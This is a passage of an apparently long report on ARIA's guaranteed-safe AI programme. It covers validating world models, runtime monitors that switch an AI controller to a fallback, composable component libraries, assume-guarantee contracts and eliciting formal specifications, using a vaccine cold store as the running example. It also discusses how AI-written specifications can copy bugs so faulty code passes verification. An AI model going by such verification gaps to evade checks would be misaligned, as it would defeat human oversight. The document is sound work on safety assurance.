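The safety guarantee depends on the world model being correct, so experts have to audit the model, and ARIA requires a modelling language that people can read. Checking a model against a list of expected contents is not enough. When Djaffal and colleagues ran such a checklist automatically, all 135 game models passed, including the 107 that did not match the reference. In another part of the experiment, they added a country's name to the description, and the structure of the models often changed while their checklist scores hardly did.

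Their results suggest two easy tests the modellers can run before the experts start. They can have several AI systems draft the model independently. If all the drafts differ, the description probably has more than one reasonable reading, and the people who wrote it should choose one. The modellers can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the name of the clinic, and see whether the draft changes. *RefineStat* (2025) adds statistical checks for probabilistic programs. Its software has the language model rewrite parts of a program when the fit fails standard reliability tests.

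The next step is to test the model on data that the modellers did not use to fit it. Randomly chosen hours are a weak test because they resemble the hours on either side, so it's better to hold back whole kinds of event, such as a heatwave or the largest deliveries. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) used a similar test on 30 simulated diabetes patients. The system used a language model to propose equations and ran six experiments on each patient, then predicted blood glucose under 12 new combinations of meals and insulin. Its predictions were more accurate than those of language models that predicted directly and those of two standard statistical methods.

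If the best model in Murphy's system predicts a new experiment badly, the language model has to propose more candidates. In his tests on simulated neurons, models with built-in randomness did much better than deterministic ones, with an error of 0.38 rather than 7.41 for one neuron.

Average accuracy can still be misleading. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. A model of the store that is excellent at 5 °C and poor at 7.5 °C will have good average accuracy, because the store is almost never at 7.5 °C. The test therefore has to concentrate on conditions where an error would change the controller's decision.

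### How much observation is enough

Suppose the store's model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 in any hour. By the bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give, it is then right for a whole day with probability at least 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the hourly probability is that low takes about 3,000 hours, or four months, without an error. If the probability were 0.001, the chance of seeing no errors in n hours would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% after 2,995 hours. If one error occurs, the test must run for about 4,700 hours in total.

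A 2.4% daily chance of a wrong model is too high for most safety-critical uses. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 requires an hourly chance of about 4 in a million. Showing that by observation alone takes about 720,000 hours, or 82 years, without an error.

The chance of at least one error in 24 hours is at most 24 × 0.001, even if the hours aren't independent. But the observation period needed does depend on independence, because 3,000 consecutive hours might all fall in a cool winter and spring and provide little evidence about August.

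The operators also need a way to recognise an error. They might count any reading more than 1.5 °C from the prediction as an error, since a gap that large is five standard deviations and would almost never happen by chance if the model were right. But a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too low would never trigger this rule, so the vaccine could get too warm while every reading stayed within 1.5 °C of the prediction.

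Nobody will wait 82 years, so other evidence has to replace most of the observation:

- **More stores.** A thousand identical stores provide 720,000 hours in a month. A heatwave or a shared software fault could affect them all at once, however, so they may be worth far fewer independent hours.
- **Deliberate experiments.** Engineers can cut the power or leave the door open and see whether the model predicts the result. They can also choose the experiments that best separate the remaining models, as both Yuh and colleagues and Murphy do. This shows how the store behaves in a blackout, but the frequency of blackouts has to come from other records.
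- **Redundancy.** Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two independent components each fail with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose the store has a backup cooler, and the vaccine is at risk only if both coolers depart from their models in the same hour. Each may then do so once in about 490 hours. Eleven weeks without an error in either would show this with 95% confidence, but only if the coolers don't share a power supply.
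- **Physical limits.** Heat can pass through the walls only so fast. If a proof covers every temperature change that physics permits, nobody has to estimate how often the unusual ones happen.

Redundancy saves the most time in theory, but it assumes that failures are independent, which is itself a claim about the world. In practice, a safety case for the store would probably combine all four, and much of it would address shared causes of failure.

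### Checking assumptions in use

A model that has passed every test can still become wrong when conditions change. ARIA proposes comparing incoming measurements with the model while the system runs, especially with the assumptions about the environment that the proof uses. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over. Suppose the store warms by 1.5 °C an hour without power. If a blackout begins when the store is at 5 °C, the measured temperature will differ from the model's prediction by five standard deviations after one hour, and the store will reach 8 °C after two. The warning is useful only if something, such as a generator, can start within that second hour.

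The choice of warning signal matters when a robot's world model is a neural network. A common method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a simulation in which this method failed. A car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks were all wrong but still agreed with one another, and the car crashed.

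Cao and Bansal instead measured the gap between the predicted and the observed state. Their software checked the worst state within a margin that grew with recent gaps, and switched to a safe fallback if that state was dangerous. This steered the car away in time. They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

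A method can also be too cautious. In a simulated task with altered conditions, the method that relied on disagreement had the fewest accidents but often stopped the robot from finishing. Cao and Bansal say that their own method gives no formal guarantee of safety, because it reacts to errors that have already appeared. It can't prevent an accident that comes before any other visible error.

### The objection that the world is too complex

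The objection that the world is too complex to model is partly right, especially for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. The store is not chaotic, because its controller halves any deviation every hour. After ten hours, only about a thousandth of an initial measurement error remains. If errors doubled every hour instead, an initial error of 0.01 °C would exceed 3 °C within nine hours. Engineers can often design a system so that errors shrink, but they can't do this for the weather or an economy.

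Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating the guarantee but may leave it very weak, as in the examples of the store with the permanently open door and the 82 years of observation. It also works only for uncertainty that the modellers know about. They can't assign a probability to a cause that nobody has thought of, although a nondeterministic model with wide limits may happen to cover it.

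They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people might not be able to read such a model or prove anything with it. A safety proof has to cover everything that might happen, while a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its course on the way.

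An experiment by Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, supports this doubt. It gave AI agents 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. Some agents had to write the rules as a program and check that it reproduced every recorded observation, while others only had to keep a description in words. With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two effort settings, the agents that wrote programs scored 74.8 and the others scored 72.5. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, agents that kept only a description completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So an AI can act competently without producing a model that a verifier could use. Even the checked programs had been tested only against recorded moves, and could still be wrong about others.

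Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on assumptions. They also argue that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That is plausible for guarantees, but testing, monitoring and restricting what an AI can reach all reduce risk to some extent, even when the model is poor.

ARIA has conceded part of the objection through its own choices. Its 2024 criteria favoured applications that scientists already understand, that can be measured in enough detail, and that aren't too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. The vaccine store meets all three criteria fairly well. ARIA suggested in 2026 that verification in fields such as climate, epidemics and the wider economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That could make scientific models easier to inspect and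 combine, but a consistent model can still be false, so a proof based on it would not show that an AI's actions are safe.

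## Making model components reusable

Building a validated model of one vaccine store takes months of fitting, auditing and observation. Most of that work concerns things that other stores also have, such as compressors, doors and insulated walls, and a team that starts from nothing has to repeat it. Suppose that twenty applications each need eight components, that auditing a component takes a month, and that a library of thirty components would cover all twenty applications. The teams would spend 160 months on audits if they worked separately, but only 30 if they shared the library, plus the time it takes to check that each component suits its new surroundings.

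Connecting components also takes time. Joining twenty kinds of model directly requires 190 translators, one for each pair, while using a common language requires only twenty. In *Formal and Informal Collaboration*, a talk at a workshop for ARIA's programme, Lynch (2024) estimated that success within three years would require more than a million lines of code and several new fields of mathematics. He thought this was possible only if the researchers became very good at collaborating.

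### What a component has to carry

People who reuse a model need more than its equations. A compressor model that engineers fitted in Norway may be wrong in Niger, even if the new users copy it exactly. They also need to know what the model connects to, what assumptions it relies on, where it holds, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it.

| Record | Example for a cooling unit | What can happen without it |
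|---|---|---|
| Interface | Takes the air temperature in °C and a cooling command, and returns the heat removed in watts | Somebody connects a model that uses Fahrenheit |
| Assumptions | Steady voltage, free space behind the unit, yearly servicing | A clinic pushes the unit against a wall |
| Valid range | Outdoor temperatures from −10 to 38 °C | A user simulates a day at 45 °C and gets a plausible figure with no data behind it |
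| Uncertainty | 40–55% of any temperature deviation remains after an hour | A user treats the best estimate, 50%, as exact |
| Evidence | Logs, tests and audits, and the exact version they apply to | The manufacturer changes a part, and users rely on tests of the old one |

The evidence is the hardest part to share. ARIA points out that a regulator or another team needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are examining. The owner may also want to keep the details secret. ARIA suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why, but says this needs further research.

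### One language for many kinds of model

Even the vaccine store needs several kinds of model. Its drifting temperature requires a differential equation, its on-off compressor requires a hybrid automaton, and its random deliveries require a Markov process, in which the chance of what happens next depends only on the present state. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, can track vials from the warehouse to the clinic.

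The single language ARIA wants would have to express all of these and join them. ARIA aims for a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which others can define the things they need, rather than a language limited to a fixed list of things. Differential equations are a small example, since they can describe both a cooling room and a growing population. The 2024 thesis argues that the world is too varied for a fixed list, and that the pioneers of AI were wrong to think people could write one by hand.

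The 2024 call for theorists asked for three ways of joining models:

- **Switching between modes.** The store follows one equation while the compressor runs and another while it is off.
- **Sharing a boundary.** The models of the room and the wall must agree on the temperature where they meet.
- **Feeding an output into an input.** The thermostat's command sets the cooling power.

The language must also combine probability with nondeterminism. ARIA suggested starting from *credal sets*, which are sets of probability distributions. A modeller who doesn't know how often staff leave the door open could then say that the probability is between 0 and 5%.

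The programme chose category theory as the basis, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine. ARIA argued in 2026 that Petri nets, hybrid automata, electronic circuits and the internal structure of programs are all diagrams, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules, so one language could represent them all. Category theory also separates how a diagram's components are connected from what each component contains, so an engineer can replace a simple equation in one component with a detailed simulation without changing the rest of the diagram. Its maps also give an exact meaning to statements such as "this model is a simplification of that one".

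ARIA calls this choice a bet, and there are reasons to doubt it. A language that can express a Petri net joined to a differential equation does not provide a way to prove anything about the combination. Specialised tools are fast because they exploit the particular form of their models, which a general language may obscure. Most engineers also don't know category theory. In his talk *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) called building such a model "useful and also complex" but considerably easier with the right tools. *AlgebraicSystems* (2022) sensibly proposes that these tools should not require expertise in category theory and should warn users when two components don't fit together.

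In August 2026, a month before the theorists were due to deliver the full definition of the language, ARIA still described it as an intended output.

### Joining components without starting the proof again

Sound abstraction lets one proof cover many products. A detailed model of a compressor might include refrigerant pressure, motor speed and voltage, and might imply that between 45 and 53% of a temperature deviation remains after an hour. A simple model that allows anything from 40 to 55% is a sound abstraction of it. A model that fixes the share at 50% gives more precise predictions, but it leaves out the other outcomes the detailed model allows, so a proof about it may not hold for the real store. Any other compressor that stays between 40 and 55% fits the same abstraction, so the proof about the rest of the store still applies.

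An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise about one component that holds as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Leave chance aside for a moment, and suppose that every disturbance has a hard limit. The contract for the air in the store could then be:

- *Assume* that outside influences change the temperature by at most 1.2 °C in an hour.
- *Guarantee* that air within 2.7 °C of the 5 °C target stays within 2.7 °C of it.

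At most 55% of a 2.7 °C deviation remains after an hour, which is 1.485 °C. Adding 1.2 °C gives 2.685 °C, which is less than 2.7 °C, so the air stays between 2.3 and 7.7 °C.

The other components also have contracts. A door with an alarm adds at most 0.9 °C an hour and everything else at most 0.3 °C, and the total of 1.2 °C satisfies the assumption in the air's contract. The vials keep their potency if the air stays between 2 and 8 °C, which the air's contract guarantees. Engineers combining the components only have to compare guarantees with assumptions. If they later install a compressor that leaves up to 60% of a deviation, the air's contract fails, because a deviation of 2.7 °C could grow to 2.82 °C (60% of 2.7 °C, plus 1.2 °C). They then have to revise the air's contract, but the door's remains valid.

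Two components can also rely on each other's guarantees, as models of a thermostat and the air around it might. The reasoning isn't circular, because each guarantee about the next hour depends only on what holds in the current hour.

In 2024 ARIA listed as an open question whether safety proofs for components could be combined into a proof for the whole system. Capucci and Myers (2026) give a partial answer in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the programme helped fund. They state one rule for joining contracts that covers simple machines, systems with randomness and partly hidden states, and differential equations with inputs. A second rule transfers a contract from a simplified model back to the detailed one.

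For differential equations, their contracts use Lyapunov functions. A *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number that behaves like stored energy: it is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system settles. Suppose the store has an anteroom, and V₁ and V₂ are Lyapunov functions for the two rooms. Each falls by itself, but heat from one room disturbs the other:

rate of change of V₁ ≤ −V₁ + 0.3 V₂

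rate of change of V₂ ≤ −V₂ + 0.5 V₁

Adding the lines shows that V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −0.5 V₁ − 0.7 V₂. This is negative until both rooms reach their target, so the joined system settles too. If the 0.3 and 0.5 were both 1.2, the sum could grow and the proof would fail. Capucci and Myers record how much of the decay a connection may use up, which they call the *slack*. Here it is half. Slacks add up as components are joined, and the proof works as long as some decay is left.

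A library could store a Lyapunov function with each component and do this sum whenever somebody connects two of them. So far Capucci and Myers have developed only the mathematics, leaving practical software to future work. A proof that a system settles down does not establish a limit on the probability of harm, but they plan to extend the framework to certificates that do.

### Failures with a common cause

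Probabilities are harder to combine than hard limits. Suppose a store loses its vaccine only if the cooling unit and the backup generator for a spare cooler both fail in the same week. The library has a model of each, with a well-tested failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per week. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in a million, which is correct only if the failures are independent. A heatwave can overload the cooling unit and overheat the generator at the same time, so the true probability may be higher.

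| Cause of the failures | Each component fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Heatwaves in 1% of weeks, when each component has a separate 10% chance of failing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Heatwaves in 0.1% of weeks, which always disable both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

No amount of separate testing can tell these cases apart if the tests only produce an average failure rate.

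Software that joins models can make this mistake by default. When two machines that behave partly at random run side by side without interacting, Capucci and Myers combine their probabilities as if the machines were independent. That is correct only if the diagram includes everything that affects both. The remedy is to make the weather a separate component and connect it to the cooling unit and the generator.

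For this to work, each component's interface must record:

- every outside condition that affects its failures, under a name that the whole library uses, so that both components refer to the same outdoor temperature;
- the probability of failure for each value of that condition, instead of one average;
- the evidence that the remaining failures are independent once those conditions are known.

The software can then calculate the risk separately for heatwaves and ordinary weather, and weight the results by how often each occurs. If a record is missing, the software should assume a joint probability of 1 in 1,000, the highest that the two separate figures allow.

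Because nobody can list every shared cause, reliability engineers often attribute a fraction of all failures to shared causes they haven't identified. If 5% of the failures in this example are shared, both components fail in about 1 week in 20,000, which is fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Reuse also allows one error to cause failures in many systems at once. If a thousand vaccine stores rely on the same compressor model and its predictions are wrong above 40 °C, one heatwave could spoil the vaccine in all of them. The library should therefore record which systems use each version of a component, so that its maintainers can warn the owners of every affected system when they find an error.

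### Changing a model and its specification

Programmers usually track changes with Git, which compares text files line by line. This works badly for models. Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) gives the example of two people editing a table, where one adds a row and the other adds a column. Git treats the new column as a change to every line, so it conflicts with the new row, even though only the cell where the two meet needs a decision. The post proposes working out the possible changes from the type of the data, including changes to the type itself, but the proof assistant the method was designed for lacked a necessary feature.

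Changes that don't conflict as edits can also be dangerous together. In the store, at most 55% of a deviation remains after an hour and disturbances add at most 1.2 °C, so the temperature can never settle above 7.67 °C. One engineer chooses a cheaper compressor that leaves up to 58%, which raises this bound to 7.86 °C. Another relaxes the door alarm, which lets disturbances reach 1.3 °C and alone would raise the bound to 7.89 °C. Each change is safe by itself, but together they raise the bound to 8.1 °C. Git would merge them because they affect different lines. ARIA wants such a merge to fail and report the violated constraint.

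Changing a model's structure may change what its specification means. Suppose engineers replace the single air temperature with separate temperatures for the top and bottom shelves. The old specification, that the air stays between 2 and 8 °C, no longer refers to anything in the model. If the engineers define the old temperature as the average of the new ones, software can translate the specification automatically, and the old proof may also carry over under the rule for simplified models. But the translated specification limits only the average, so the store would count as safe even with the top shelf at 9 °C and the bottom at 3 °C. People must decide whether to require both shelves to stay within the range, and the tool should alert them to that choice. If they add the requirement, the proof needs new work.

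Declared changes are still valuable, because they let software carry old data into the new structure. The essay *changing the frame*, from Ink & Switch, a research lab that works on CatColab, shows this with US airline tickets. A language model imports the data under loose rules and proposes stricter ones, and a conventional program checks each against the data. Many but not all of the proposals pass. The language model is then asked to move the airport details, which several tables repeat, into a table of their own. The essay argues that ordinary databases make it easy to set up a structure but hard to change it. Its example is a table of past flights, so it doesn't show that proofs about a changing physical system would carry over to a new structure as easily.

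### What exists

CatColab, the programme's most visible modelling tool, is a web application in which several people can edit a formal model together. The Topos Institute, which specialises in applied category theory, announced the first version in *Introducing CatColab* (2024). The March 2026 version lets users join Petri nets. In an example from the institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), a user adds vaccination to an existing epidemic model without rewriting the rest. By June, according to the institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users could join models by sharing variables in every modelling language that CatColab supports. They could also build systems of differential equations from parts, see a diagram of how the parts connect, and go back to earlier versions.

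Each of these examples joins parts of the same kind, either Petri nets with Petri nets or equations with equations. ARIA's goal also requires joining parts of different kinds. Neither announcement mentions contracts or probability bounds.

AlgebraicJulia is an older family of modelling packages for the programming language Julia. In the March 2026 release of its core package, Catlab, 27 people are credited (*AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*). Another package handles the stock-and-flow diagrams that epidemiologists use. Baez, Li and colleagues built it because existing tools could not assemble large diagrams from smaller ones and did not separate a diagram from its interpretation, which made both harder to reuse (*Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, 2022). *GATlab* (2024) describes a library of more than 90 reusable theories, but these are mathematical structures such as groups,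 so an engineer would still have to write the compressor model. In June 2026 the link between AlgebraicJulia and CatColab was only a proof of concept.

The Topos Institute reports 96 merged code changes in the 97 days before the March release, which is a measure of how fast the software is developing. A better measure for a library would be how many audited components a second team has used, and how much time they saved. In *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai*, Ink & Switch, which maintains the software that synchronises CatColab documents, called it "the likely outcome" that the wider programme would miss some of its goals, but thought the open-source building blocks would be valuable anyway.

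Engineers have shared physical models for decades. Modelica, a modelling language from the late 1990s, has a standard library of about 1,400 component models and 1,200 functions. A Modelica heat connector carries a temperature and a heat flow. When a user joins two connectors, the software makes the temperatures equal and the flows add up to zero, which is the shared boundary that ARIA asks for. This shows that a common interface can support a large library across several fields of engineering. But engineers mainly use Modelica for simulation, which follows one course of events at a time, while a safety proof has to cover every possible one.

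Mathlib, the mathematics library of the proof assistant Lean, shows that reuse can work for proofs. By 2025 it contained more than 200,000 theorems from more than 500 contributors. In 2022 a team used it to complete a formal proof of a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze without formalising the basics again. Unlike a proved theorem, however, a compressor model may become inaccurate when the manufacturer changes a supplier. A library for guaranteed-safe AI would therefore need people to keep testing its components for as long as anyone uses them.

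## Getting formal specifications from experts

Engineers can take a compressor model from a shared library, but they have to ask people what a vaccine store should achieve. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because there is nothing else to compare it with. Most users can't read a logical formula, so much of specification elicitation consists of turning formal statements into something a nurse or a regulator can accept or reject.

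A team would start by listing the ways the store could cause harm, then interview the people who run, use and regulate it. The team would write each requirement in a restricted form of English, translate it into logic, and show the experts examples of days that the formula allows and days that it forbids. Whenever the experts disagreed with an example, the team would correct the requirement and try again, until the experts were ready to sign.

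### Hazards, interviews and a first draft

Knowing which properties to specify is one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), an overview of four case studies. A hazard analysis gives the interviews with experts a starting point. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses one to develop formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress. For the vaccine store, the hazards include warm or frozen vaccine, a clinic with no vaccine to give, and a staff member locked inside. A temperature limit covers only some of these, since a controller could keep the store at 5 °C all year by never unlocking the door and still leave clinics without vaccine.

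Each expert knows only part of the answer. A pharmacist knows how much warmth the vaccine tolerates, and a nurse knows that staff wedge the door open with a crate during deliveries. A supply chain involves many such people, so interviews like those of HASH's team can number in the dozens. ARIA wants tools for cases like this, where knowledge is partial, unspoken or divided between several parties.

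The team then needs to write the answers down precisely. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses a restricted English called FRETISH, in which a requirement has up to seven parts. One is simply the word "shall", and the other six correspond to questions. In a NASA tutorial, an engineer formalises a requirement for an autopilot by asking what the system should achieve, when the requirement applies and what triggers it. Similar questions work for the store:

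| Field | Question for the experts | Answer for the store |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When does the requirement apply? | While the store contains vaccine |
| Condition | What triggers it? | The start of any 24-hour period |
| Component | What has to meet it? | The refrigerated store |
| Probability | How certain must it be? | At least 99.99% |
| Timing | For how long? | For 24 hours |
| Response | What must be true? | The air is above 2 °C and below 8 °C |

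If the engineer leaves the scope blank, FRET applies the requirement at all times, so even an empty store would have to stay cold. Filling in the fields makes people notice such choices. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a case study on an aircraft engine controller, the industrial partner found the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the originals and said that the tool forces people to think about what a requirement means. This is the opinion of one partner, whose engineers were already used to writing requirements.

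### Three meanings of one sentence

The health officer's original request was probably "Keep it between 2 and 8 °C". No store can promise that without exception, so the sentence needs a limit, and it could reasonably mean any of these:

- The chance of *ever leaving* the range in 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000.
- The chance of spending more than 30 minutes outside it *in total* is at most 1 in 10,000.
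- The chance of a *single excursion* longer than 15 minutes is at most 1 in 10,000.

The draft in the table limits the chance of ever leaving the range. FRET translates a draft into temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always" and "until". If the draft includes a probability, FRET uses an extended form of probabilistic computation tree logic, in which the requirement is:

P≤0.0001 [ F≤1440 ( |x| ≥ 1 ) ]

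As before, |x| reaches 1 when the air is at 2 or 8 °C. F≤1440 means "within the next 1,440 minutes" (24 hours), and P≤0.0001 means the probability of this must be at most 1 in 10,000.

The other two meanings require adding a counter c to the world model. For the total time, c goes up by one for every minute outside the range, and the condition in the formula becomes c > 30. For the longest excursion, c also returns to zero whenever the temperature comes back into range, and the condition becomes c > 15.

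Suppose the air rises to 8.2 °C after a delivery and is above the limit for ten minutes. Whether this was a good day depends on the meaning:

| Day | Never outside | At most 30 minutes in total | No excursion over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-minute rise to 8.2 °C | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Four ten-minute rises to 8.2 °C | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| One twenty-minute rise to 8.2 °C | Fails | Passes | Fails |
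| One ten-minute rise to 20 °C | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The example also reveals a fault in the world model. The store's equation gives the temperature only once an hour, so it can miss a ten-minute rise. A proof based on that equation could be valid even if the real store repeatedly went above 8 °C between the hourly values. The team therefore needs a model with steps of a minute or less, which it learns only by asking what the requirement means.

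The figure of 1 in 10,000 is hard to judge as well. It means a bad day about every 27 years for one store, but about every ten days across a network of 1,000 stores. People may also disagree about how low the figure should be, since a stricter limit costs money that a clinic could spend on more vaccine. ARIA says it is an open problem how the people affected should deliberate about such limits and how to combine their conflicting preferences.

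ARIA's 2026 thesis also suggests setting limits relative to doing nothing. If the old thermostat lets the store leave its range on 3 days in 10,000, an AI controller that does so on 2 would exceed the fixed limit but still improve on the thermostat. The experts have to say which comparison matters to them.

### Questions that separate the readings

The days in the table make good questions for the health officer, and software can find such days automatically. An AI system writes several candidate formulas, and the software searches for a day that one of them allows and another forbids. The software then shows the officer a description of that day in ordinary words, and the officer decides whether the day is acceptable. If the officer rejects the ten-minute rise to 8.2 °C, only the formula that forbids ever leaving the range remains. If the officer accepts it, a second question, about four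 such rises, distinguishes between the other two meanings. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, three questions are enough to choose among eight.

Lahiri describes TiCoder, which does this for computer programs. It looks for inputs on which AI-written programs give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement is large, and the developers only had to answer questions about examples.

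Some requests are too vague for this method. "Keep any warm periods short", for example, gives no number to compare. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first asks for missing numbers, times and conditions. It then writes several formulas, translates them back into English and asks about the differences. In a human evaluation, it clarified about 94% of the defective requirements. But the ten people who answered its questions in the main experiment had at least three years' experience with the logic, so a nurse might find the questions harder.

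General-purpose language models may not notice when a requirement is ambiguous and needs clarifying. On Fang and colleagues' own benchmark, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, identified ambiguous requirements with 43–55% accuracy. Three computer science students with brief training reached 72%, and a specially trained detector reached 93%. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) instead measures how uncertain the language model is at each step of the translation. If the uncertainty is too high, it consults a second model and, if necessary, the user.

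Good questions also depend on having the right candidates. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), ChatGPT missed at least one valid reading of two out of five ambiguous sentences. In the store, a ten-minute rise to 20 °C is within both the limit on total time and the limit on single excursions. If the officer accepts brief excursions but rejects this one, none of the three candidates is right. The officer is probably thinking of the heat that the vials absorb, so the team must return to the interviews and add the vials to the model.

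### Contradictory and trivial requirements

Requirements that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose one requires an alarm whenever the door has been open for more than a minute, and another forbids alarms during deliveries. The controller can satisfy both if deliveries are quick, but if staff hold the door open for five minutes during a delivery, it has to break one. Requirements are *realisable* if some controller could satisfy all of them whatever its surroundings do, within the stated assumptions. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates FRET's check for realisability.

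A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Lahiri recommends testing specifications with examples. A specification should accept outputs known to be right and reject altered versions of them. For the store, the team could take the record of a good day, change it so that nobody could get in to fetch vaccine, and check whether the altered record still meets the requirements. If it does, the specification is missing a requirement.

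A conditional requirement is automatically true if its condition never occurs. For example, "If the air is above 8 °C and the backup cooler is off, the alarm sounds" is true in a model where the backup cooler never switches off. Software can detect this by checking whether the condition ever occurs. A related error is harder to spot. Suppose the rule is that staff may override the controller except during deliveries and power cuts, and an AI system translates it as "if there is no delivery and no power cut, staff may override the controller". During a delivery or power cut, the condition is false, so the statement is true whether or not staff can override the controller. The translation therefore doesn't forbid the overrides that the rule was meant to prevent.

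Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found this error repeatedly. A requirement of this form was the hardest of the 15 they tested, and six language models translated it correctly in 17% of attempts. The models were correct in 27% of attempts on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They often formalised one half and left out the other. Both requirements are short and easy to understand in English.

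### How often AI-written specifications are right

Newcomb and Ochoa took their requirements from real software projects. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used programming exercises. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) used public repositories to collect specifications in TLA+, a language that engineers often use for distributed software.

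| Experiment | What the AI had to write | How the researchers judged it | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Temporal-logic formulas for 15 requirements | By hand | 83% right at the first attempt |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Lean specifications for 300 problems | Test cases and AI judges | 57.7% at the first attempt |
| Yang and colleagues | Specifications for 164 problems in the proof assistant Rocq | Proofs about test cases | 28% |
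| Bisharat and colleagues | TLA+ specifications | Exhaustive checking of each model's states | 16%, or 26% when given the names to use |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking. Yang and colleagues' figure is low partly because they also counted a specification as a failure when the AI couldn't find a proof about it, and because they used models from late 2025. More attempts also help. In four attempts, Claude Opus 5 produced at least one acceptable specification for 81.3% of Wang, Yuan and colleagues' problems, but outside a benchmark somebody has to recognise which one is right. Stronger models have come out since, so current rates are probably higher. None of the experiments tested probability limits like the store's.

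Progress can be fast where software can easily test specifications. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had an AI model write each specification in two forms, one that describes the correct answer and one that a computer can run on test cases. They then trained a fairly small open model by rewarding it when its specifications passed, and its success rate rose from 4.5% to 65.7%. Two experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks and found 90 correct.

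All ten errors were missing assumptions about the input, which is the less dangerous kind of error for safety. If the store's specification leaves out the assumption that the outdoor temperature stays below 38 °C, a proof has to cover hotter days too. Such a proof may be impossible to find, but any proof that is found will cover at least as much as people wanted.

Errors that an AI copies from the system under test are more dangerous, because the faulty system can then pass verification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty programs, each with its English requirement, without telling them that the code was wrong. A faithful specification would make verification fail, and the models wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers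 had switched off the models' reasoning and couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications. Few faulty programs passed verification, but when one did, the specification had usually copied the bug, as in 27 of 33 cases for GPT-5.5.

Having the models think about the requirement before looking at the code raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. It seems safer not to show the AI the code at all. This is easy for the store, because the requirement concerns the temperature and the door and doesn't depend on how the controller works.

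### Whether the errors only move

Critics object that verification only moves errors from the code to the specification. Verifiers don't catch errors in the specification. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) used 182 short programs whose formal specifications didn't match their English descriptions. The programs were written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 passed verification.

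The usual reply is that a specification is short enough for people to audit. The store's temperature limit fits on one line, while the controller's code might have thousands of lines and the proof many more. Auditors therefore have much less to read, but a short formula can still be hard to understand.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could interpret formal specifications. Participants saw a game of capture the flag and a formal specification of 17 to 49 symbols, then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They did not do measurably better with shorter specifications, English versions or diagrams.

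The most worrying result for safety is that participants tended to approve specifications, and when one allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. People seem to do better when they only have to say what a formula means. Participants in the studies behind *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), who had some training in logic, generally translated formulas into English well but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. An auditor, however, has to foresee what a specification permits, as Siu and colleagues' participants had to.

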